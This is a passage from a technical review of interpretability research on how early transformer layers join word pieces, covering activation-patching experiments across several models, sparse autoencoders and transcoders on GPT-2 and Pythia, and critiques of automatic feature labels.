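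The researchers copied activations from the successful run into the unsuccessful one and measured how closely the result resembled the intact word "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, patching the attention output of layer 1 raised the average similarity from about 0.44 to 0.69, which is 53% of the way to the 0.91 that a full reconstruction would have reached. Patching any component before layer 1 had no effect, and patching attention in later layers had little.

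In other pairs, the two words shared a first piece, such as the "fo" in "folder" and "food". Attention in layer 1 then moved almost the same information for both words, and patching it closed only 1% of the gap. Patching the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. So attention carries a signal from the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece at the current position.

Two controls make this more convincing. When Busigin and Pinter patched in activations from an unrelated word, they closed only 8% of the gap for attention and 12% for the MLP. When they repeated the attention experiment on pairs of ordinary words such as "the cat" and "a cat", patching closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Layer 1 attention also moves information between words, but the effect is about eight times larger within a word.

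Most of the signal passes through three of the layer's attention heads. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, but patching all three closed 39%. Testing components separately can therefore badly underestimate their combined effect, which is another reason to be careful with failed tests of single neurons. The heads' output is only slightly aligned with the embedding of the intact word (the average cosine similarity is 0.053), and the MLP does most of the reconstruction.

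In Llama 2, setting the MLP output of layer 1 to zero at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and doing the same to layer 0 caused similar damage. By this measure, the first MLP is important but no more so than the second, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the first layer has a unique role. The comparison is limited because it covers only the MLP at one position, while Lad and colleagues removed whole layers at every position.

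In longer words, the middle tokens pass information along. Corrupting any one of these positions in a successful run mattered at only two or three layers, and those layers came about one layer later for each step along the word. Corrupting all of them together reduced canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. Llama 2 needs few extra layers to handle longer words. The last position held enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words.

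### Why GPT-2 XL takes longer

Busigin and Pinter found that attention and the MLP played the same roles in all 12 of their models, but the process took very different numbers of layers. To measure how many, they copied the whole residual stream at the last piece from the successful run to the unsuccessful one, after one layer at a time. The table shows the results for eight models, and its last three columns give the first layer at which the copy closed at least 80% of the gap.

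| Model | Position method | Layers | Gap closed after layer 1 | Two-token words | Three-token words | Four-token words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 82.8% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 60.5% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | Rotary | 16 | 59.9% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | Distance penalty | 30 | 51.0% | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned table | 32 | 15.7% | 10 | 13 | 14 |
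| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned table | 24 | 4.0% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned table | 36 | 2.3% | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned table | 48 | 2.3% | 7 | 14 | 17 |

In GPT-2 XL, two full layers of attention and MLP bring the last token of a multi-token word only 2.3% of the way, and only two-token words reach 80% within the early layers.

The 2.3% figure means that the model has not finished collecting information from the first piece of a word by the end of layer 1, though layers 0 and 1 may have collected some. After the copy, later layers can still attend to the first piece of the unsuccessful word ("err" in the earlier example) and overwrite what the researchers inserted. In the models with learned position tables, the first piece remained important until somewhere between layers 5 and 8. Kamoda and colleagues' finding that heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small link the pieces of words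 is compatible with this, because it shows where the heads attend but not how much they contribute.

Patching after layer 0 has almost no effect in XL, which is hard to reconcile with reading the first layer's fragility as a sign of detokenization. If layer 0 were indispensable because it joins the pieces of words, the effect should be large. The two findings fit together better if layer 0 mainly prepares individual tokens and the layers after it do most of the joining.

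GPT-2 Large has 12 fewer layers than XL but also takes until layer 7 to join two-token words, which suggests that XL's greater depth doesn't explain why it takes so many layers. GPT-2 Small was not among the 12 models. It has only 12 layers, so it cannot spread the joining of a four-token word over 17 and must either finish in fewer layers or join the tokens less completely. Evidence from layer 0 of Small may therefore be a poor guide to how layer 0 of XL contributes to joining tokens.

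Busigin and Pinter think the difference comes from how each model represents position. All six models with rotary embeddings were fast, and all five with a learned position table were slow. In a rotary model, attention scores depend directly on the distance between two tokens, so a head in layer 1 can easily attend to the previous token. GPT-2's position embeddings encode only absolute positions, such as 500 and 499, so the model has to compute that these are adjacent, which may take several layers. BLOOM, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, was in between.

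Busigin and Pinter say this explanation is untested, but they did check several alternatives. Size, depth, width, training text and type of neuron all vary within both the fast and slow groups, so none of them separates the two. Pythia's parallel layout of attention and MLP doesn't explain the difference either, because Llama 2 runs them in sequence and is still fast. The tokenizer is harder to rule out, since all five slow models use GPT-2's tokenizer and GPT-J is the only fast model that does. However, GPT-J and GPT-Neo share both that tokenizer and a training set, the Pile, and patching after layer 1 closed 82.8% of the gap in GPT-J but 4.0% in GPT-Neo.

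There are also reasons to doubt the proposed mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, Kamoda and colleagues found that the position terms in layer 0 already favour the nearest tokens, so the model does not seem to need several layers to work out which tokens are close. The inputs in the patching experiments were also extremely short. Each was a two-token word after a single start marker, so a head at the last piece could attend to only three positions. Even a head with no position information would give the first piece about a third of its attention, if nothing else drew it elsewhere. Failure to locate the previous token would hardly explain a figure as low as 2.3% on its own. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with rotary embeddings and one with a learned position table.

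The experiments also don't directly test words that actually need detokenization. XL's results come from 4,918 pairs made from 7,521 words that its tokenizer stores as single tokens. A word such as "Libertarian" has no single token, so there is no intact version to compare with. The artificial splits are also rare in training text, because the tokenizer normally encodes a word like "poor" as one token. XL may need 14 layers for an odd three-way split of a common word, but fewer for a name that appeared in the same three pieces thousands of times during training.

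### Does the model look words up or build them?

*From Tokens to Words*, a 2024 study by Kaplan and colleagues, includes such naturally split words. The researchers worked mainly with Llama 2 7B and argued that language models have an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. Their evidence includes the test described earlier, in which the model could usually write out a whole word from the vector at its last piece. In Busigin and Pinter's summary, attention gathers the pieces in the early layers, and the MLP then retrieves a representation of the word.

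The two studies thus describe the roles of attention and the MLP similarly, but they differ on how the MLP performs its role. In the retrieval account, the right combination of pieces calls up a stored word, in line with Geva and colleagues' description of neurons as keys and values. Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP instead composes the representation gradually. When they multiplied the output of Llama 2's layer 1 MLP by a factor α between 0 and 4, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined. Since there was no step or threshold, they conclude that the MLP does not perform a discrete lookup.

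That conclusion is too strong, because a lookup could produce the same curve. Suppose the residual stream is (1, 0) and the MLP retrieves a stored vector (0, 3) in a single all-or-nothing step. Their sum is normally (1, 3). Scaling the retrieved vector by α gives (1, 3α), whose cosine similarity to (1, 3) is 0.32 at α = 0, 0.96 at 0.5, 1 at 1 and 0.97 at 4. The curve rises and falls smoothly even though the retrieval is all-or-nothing. Scaling the MLP's output tests how the rest of the model responds to more or less of it. Testing whether the MLP has a threshold would require scaling the signal that attention brings in and measuring how the MLP's output changes.

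The artificial splits are better evidence that the model builds words from their pieces. A tokenizer that stores "poor" as one token would seldom have split it into "po" and "or" during training, so the model had little chance to store an entry for that pair. Its success on many such splits suggests a more general ability to combine pieces. This argument does not apply to names and technical terms that are always split the same way, because a stored entry for them would be easy to learn and useful. Llama 2 may build some words and look up others, and neither study tested which GPT-2 XL does.

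## What sparse autoencoders find in the early layers

Because different phrases can activate the same neuron, researchers have looked for features in directions in activation space instead of in single neurons. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to search for these directions one at a time in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions at once from the model's activations alone.

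### How an SAE works

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer. Researchers run a language model on a large body of text, record the vector x at one place in the network, and train the SAE to reproduce x while keeping most of its hidden units inactive. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained at the AI company Anthropic,

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

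Each number in f is the activation of one learned feature. The matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes activity, as a smooth substitute for counting active features, and λ sets the balance between them. The directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

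The toy case with three neurons shows why the penalty matters. There, "social security" produced the activations (2, 2, 2), while "prime factors", "credit card" and "blood pressure" each activated one neuron at strength 3. An SAE could reconstruct (2, 2, 2) perfectly in two ways:

| Reconstruction of (2, 2, 2) | Active features | Σ\|fᵢ\| | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 along each neuron's own direction | 3 | 6 | 0.60 |
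| 3.46 along (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 1 | 3.46 | 0.35 |

Training therefore favours a separate feature for "social security". The encoder can compute it as ReLU((2/√3)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 2√3), which is 3.46 on "social security" and zero on the other three phrases. The SAE can have four features even though the layer has only three neurons. A feature for a common phrase reduces the penalty more than one for a rare phrase, so the features an SAE learns depend on the training text as well as the model.

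Anthropic first tried to build language models with more interpretable neurons, such as the SoLU models. Bricken and colleagues gave up this approach because training can favor polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Suppose that a text contains one of four equally likely features, each followed by a different token, and that a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and must choose among three equally likely tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues concluded that it was better to train an ordinary model and decompose its activations afterwards.

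### Starting with a one-layer model

"Towards Monosemanticity" (Bricken et al., 2023) studies a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. It uses 8 billion recorded activations of those neurons to train sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. Most of its detailed analysis concerns an autoencoder with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

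One of these features activates on Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for those above 5. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activity correlated at 0.74 with an automatic test for Arabic script. It misses some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-", which a different feature covers.

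Examining individual neurons would not have revealed this feature. Of the 512 neurons, only one has any Arabic among the 20 examples that activate it most strongly, and only one of those 20 is Arabic. The feature's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracks the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from different random weights, an SAE for that model had a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. Removing the original feature made the model assign lower probability to Arabic tokens, which is evidence that the model uses the feature.

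The researchers chose this feature and those for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 encoding because a program can recognize the relevant text. They warn that most features would be harder to test.

Bricken and colleagues studied a model with only one layer, so its MLP is both the first and the last, and a feature's effect on the prediction is almost a simple multiplication by the output weights. They chose a one-layer model partly for this reason and acknowledge that it may limit how far the results generalize. The Arabic feature shows that a first MLP can contain clear features that can't be found by looking at single neurons. However, multiplying by the output weights wouldn't be enough to check a feature's effects in layer 0 of GPT-2 XL, because that layer's output passes through later layers.

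### GPT-2 Small, layer by layer

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) released twelve SAEs, one for the residual stream at the start of each layer. Each has 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the stream, and was trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText. To test a reconstruction, Bloom substituted it for the real residual stream and measured the model's prediction loss, which is normally about 3.3.

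| SAE | Where it reads the residual stream | Variance explained | Features active per token | Features that ever activate | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Before layer 0 | 99.2% | 12.2 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | After layer 0 | 98.4% | 14.7 | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | After layer 1 | 98.1% | 18.8 | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 3 | After layer 2 | 97.0% | 25.8 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | After layer 3 | 95.8% | 33.1 | 97.7% | 3.44 |
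| 8 | After layer 7 | 92.6% | 65.5 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | After layer 10 | 93.3% | 59.2 | 100% | 3.57 |

The early SAEs reconstruct more of the variance with fewer active features. This fits the view that the residual stream contains less information in the early layers, but part of the trend comes from the training. Bloom used the same sparsity coefficient λ for every layer, although the residual stream vectors grow with depth. Doubling the size of a vector quadruples its squared error but only doubles the sparsity penalty, so sparsity counted for less in training the later SAEs.

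Bloom's hand-picked examples become broader with depth. In SAE 2, one feature promotes the first names of presidents, and another activates on "c" when the tokenizer has split it off the start of a word. SAE 5 has a feature for short passages of thanks or apology, and SAE 10 has one for violence and conflict.

SAE 0 receives the sum of the token and position embeddings before any attention head or neuron has acted. Its features therefore describe the embeddings and cannot be evidence about the neurons of layer 0, despite the shared number. SAE 1 is the first SAE in the set that depends on those neurons.

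### The "Marvel Cinematic Universe" feature

A researcher can go wrong by relying on an automatic label. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo labels feature 4660 of SAE 0 "terms related to the Marvel Cinematic Universe", while GPT-4o mini labels it "references to the concept of the universe".

The first label cannot be right. At this point the vector for " Universe" contains nothing about the tokens before it, so the feature has the same activation on " Universe" in "Marvel Cinematic Universe" and in "Miss Universe" if the word is at the same position. GPT-3.5 Turbo probably made this error because it was given excerpts about Marvel films and described the excerpts rather than the word.

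Neuronpedia also lists the tokens that would gain most in output score from the feature's direction. Because GPT-2 uses the same token table for input and output, the list for SAE 0 also shows which token embeddings the direction resembles. The top tokens are " Universe" (4.18), " universe" (2.34), " universes" (1.75) and " cosmos" (1.70). The feature is active on 0.008% of tokens, about 250 of the 3.1 million in Neuronpedia's sample.

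The list is strong evidence that the feature is about the word, but it describes the decoder direction, and the encoder determines what activates the feature. The two usually match. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that for 89% of the features they classed as responding to a single token, the token that activated the feature most also came first in the list of output scores. Feature 4660 therefore probably detects " Universe". Its activation records would show whether it also activates on " universe" or " galaxy".

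A researcher could settle the matter for this SAE by testing every combination of token and position. The SAE was built for texts of 128 tokens, so there are only about 6.4 million combinations. GPT-4o mini's label, "references to the concept of the universe", might also fail such a test, because it would include phrases such as "everything that exists", which no single token expresses, and exclude the beauty pageant.

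The same thing happened with other features of SAE 0:

| Feature | GPT-3.5 Turbo's label | GPT-4o mini's label | Highest output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23751 | "phrases related to being first or starting something" | "instances of the word 'First.'" | "First" 3.50, "first" 2.41, "Firstly" 2.41 |
| 8352 | Posts with the word "Post" and various numerical identifiers | "instances of the word 'Post.'" | "Post" 4.04, "post" 2.54, " Post" 2.41 |

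The plainer label fits better for both features. The output scores of feature 23751 also include "Fourth" at 1.87 and "Second" at 1.77, so it might also activate weakly on other ordinal words. For feature 8352, the identifiers in the first label can't matter, since they are separate tokens.

These mistakes do not seem rare. Cho and colleagues checked whether the Neuronpedia label of each single-token feature in Bloom's SAEs contained the token that activated it most, and only 64% did. Some of the other labels may be acceptable paraphrases, but a reader who searched the labels for these tokens would miss over a third of the features.

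A label about context is harder to dismiss in later layers. Feature 24117 of SAE 4, which reads the output of layer 3, has labels about being the "first" in some context and about groundbreaking achievements. Its top output scores on Neuronpedia are for " responders", " baseman" and " installment". These words follow "first", whereas feature 23751's list consisted of variants of "First" and other ordinals. By this point, attention has brought in information from earlier tokens, so the feature could distinguish "the first woman in space" from "first, wash your hands", but we would need to look at its activations to know whether it does.

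### Interpretability scores by depth

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with other directions in the residual stream of Pythia 70M, a model with only six layers, by applying OpenAI's explanation score to 150 features per method. The other directions were the individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA).

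SAE features scored much higher than the alternatives overall, but their advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 they did about as well as ICA, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the other methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers. They also suggest that later features may be more complex, or may be best described by their effects on the output, which the explaining model did not see. The scores alone don't show which of these explanations is right.

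High average scores also hide a lot of variation between features. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of the layer 1 SAE without selecting them:

| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words that begin with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", with weaker activity on names and some nouns | 0.57 |
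| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The two highest-scoring explanations describe particular characters. This matches GPT-2 XL, where explanations based on form were more precise than the rest. An early layer with many such features would score well even if the SAE had found little more than how tokens are spelled.

The comparison also has limited relevance to early neurons because its baseline is the individual dimensions of the residual stream, which researchers have little reason to expect to be meaningful. MLP neurons would be a stronger baseline.

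### How much do the features add to token identity?

If an SAE feature in an early layer only reports the current token, it tells us nothing that the embedding table doesn't. Cho and colleagues looked for such features among 3.9 million in six models, including all of Bloom's SAEs. From each feature's 20 strongest activating tokens, they calculated

gap = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁ and purity = share of the 20 entries that are forms of one word,

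where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations. A single-token feature needs a gap of at least 0.3 and a purity of at least 0.6, and its main token must be a whole word.

In GPT-2 Small, 364 features qualified, and 91% of them were in SAE 0. SAE 0 reads the embeddings, so this result is weak evidence about what GPT-2's first layer does with them, or about whether early layers detect tokens.

The definition is strict enough that only about 1.35% of the features in SAE 0 qualified, although none of them can depend on anything except token and position. The two criteria partly conflict. If the 20 entries are separate occurrences, a perfect " Universe" detector would have 20 nearly equal activations, and so a gap close to zero. If they are different vocabulary entries, a purity of 0.6 requires 12 forms of one word, and few words have that many. In either case, the definition rejects many features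 that a reader would call token detectors.

In SAE 0, 86.8% of the features have no close match among the directions of SAE 1, but only 16.0% of SAE 1's features lack a close match in SAE 2. Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 main directions of each SAE's features, using a measure that is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. It was 0.26 between SAE 0 and SAE 1, and 0.95 between SAE 1 and SAE 2. Two unrelated 50-dimensional spaces within GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would also score about 0.26, or √(50/768).

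After one layer, the main feature directions are almost unrelated to those of the embeddings, and from then on they change slowly. This agrees well with Lad and colleagues' suggestion that layer 0 converts tokens into the form the rest of the network uses. The result doesn't show whether attention or the MLP is responsible, or how much of the change concerns context.

Cho and colleagues also removed single-token features and measured the model's score for the token in question. The score fell significantly in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE. Removing a feature in an early layer lowered the score by disrupting later layers, while removing one in a late layer changed the output directly. But the outcome depended on how the SAE had been trained, so evidence that the model needs a feature partly reflects the SAE used. With the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the token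 recovered to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time.

### Giving the SAE the token for free

Dooms and Wilhelm (2024) argue in *Tokenized SAEs* that SAEs learn too many token features because of their training text. Common tokens and short phrases recur far more often than any particular long-range pattern, so an SAE lowers its loss most by devoting features to them. In Bloom's SAEs, reconstruction error was indeed lower for more common tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in medium-sized SAEs such as Bloom's mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

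The first 21 features of SAE 8, two thirds of the way through GPT-2 Small, were labelled by hand. Nine respond to a single token, such as "told" or "Pier", and four more to a collection of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Token features evidently occur in later layers too, so finding them in layer 1 doesn't show that layer 1 specializes in tokens.

Their remedy is to add a table with one learned vector for each token t in the vocabulary:

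x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_lookup(t).

The encoder is unchanged. The table supplies the usual vector for the current token, so the features can mainly represent what the context adds. Training starts with the table set to the activations the model produces when it reads each token alone after a start marker.

Dooms and Wilhelm tested this mainly with SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. On layer 8, the tokenized SAEs reconstructed the residual stream as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of their features activated strongly on any token by itself. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final performance six to ten times faster. In a blind rating of 20 features from each SAE, average complexity was 1.7 for the ordinary SAE and 3.0 for the tokenized one, on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (a deep semantic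 concept). The researchers caution that this sample is small.

Some of the gain may come from size. The table adds 50,257 vectors to an SAE with 12,288 features, and the count of active features excludes them. A fair comparison would also include an ordinary SAE with the same total number of vectors.

The experiments start at layer 5, so they don't measure how much context the features add in GPT-2 Small's first layers. The answer for SAE 0 is already known, because a table of tokens would reconstruct everything except position. SAEs 1 to 4 are more interesting, because Gibson's neurons for topics and dialects have already contributed to the residual stream there. Training tokenized SAEs at those points would show how much of the stream the current token doesn't explain.

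### Transcoders and circuit tracing

An SAE describes the vectors in a network but not how an MLP turns one vector into another. A transcoder addresses this by learning to imitate the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, apart from the shift at the input, and changed the target:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|.

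Here x is the input to the MLP and TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The transcoder is a wider MLP with few active units, and it can replace the original. On GPT-2 Small, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B, transcoders preserved the models' predictions at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active features.

The advantage is that connections between features become easy to calculate. If an earlier transcoder feature has activation f and direction d, and a later one has encoder vector e, the direct contribution of the first to the second is

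f × (d · e).

Only f depends on the text. The dot product is fixed once the transcoders are trained, so it describes the connection on every input. By contrast, the effect of one SAE feature on another across an MLP varies with the text, because it passes through thousands of neurons.

Circuit tracing applies this formula backwards. Starting from one feature, the researcher finds the earlier features that contributed most, then repeats the search for each of those until the path reaches the first layer. There, the researcher computes a "de-embedding", which is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with every token embedding. This is much like ranking tokens by a neuron's input weights. For one feature in the layer 0 transcoder of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of mostly Polish surnames.

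To test the method, Dunefsky and colleagues picked features from the layer 8 transcoder at random and tried to explain them without reading any text that activated them. They traced feature 355 back to layer 0 features for semicolons, years such as 1973, and an opening bracket. A layer 6 feature also contributed, and it connected most strongly to surname features in layer 0. From this they guessed that feature 355 detects semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the text that activated the feature most strongly, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

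This is the best evidence so far that the effects of first-layer features can be traced. The path connects a semicolon feature in layer 0 to a specific use eight layers later. But the method takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to the year. Any error in a transcoder also carries over into the circuit.

Dunefsky and colleagues remark that features of the first MLP tend to respond to single tokens. They thought this made the blind tests too easy, since the active layer 0 features could reveal much of the hidden text, so they did not let themselves use that information in six of the studies. They do not report what share of the features respond this way, and a de-embedding always returns a list of tokens, even for a feature that responds to the surrounding topic. As defined, a de-embedding also skips LayerNorm's scaling, so it may rank rare tokens such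 as "oglu" too high.

The only count of context-free features comes from a much deeper layer of another model. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features each from a transcoder and an SAE at layer 15 of Pythia 410M, without knowing which features came from which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's. Six of the transcoder's and 16 of the SAE's seemed to respond to one token regardless of context. A possible reason is that an SAE has to reproduce the token information already in the residual stream, while a transcoder only has to reproduce what the MLP adds. The same comparison at layer 0 of GPT-2 would show how much its first MLP adds to the embedding.

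### What this means for GPT-2 XL

None of these studies trained an SAE or a transcoder on GPT-2 XL. The nearest equivalent for XL is still the 2023 search in layer 10.

Anyone extending these results to XL would need to choose the SAE's size carefully. Dooms and Wilhelm found that as an SAE grows, each feature activates on fewer tokens. Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small have 24,576 features, about half the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so many tokens must share features. An SAE for XL with the same ratio of features to model width would have 51,200 features, slightly more than the vocabulary. It could give almost every token its own feature, and XL's first layers would then look more cleanly divided into token detectors than Small's, even if both models represented tokens in the same way.
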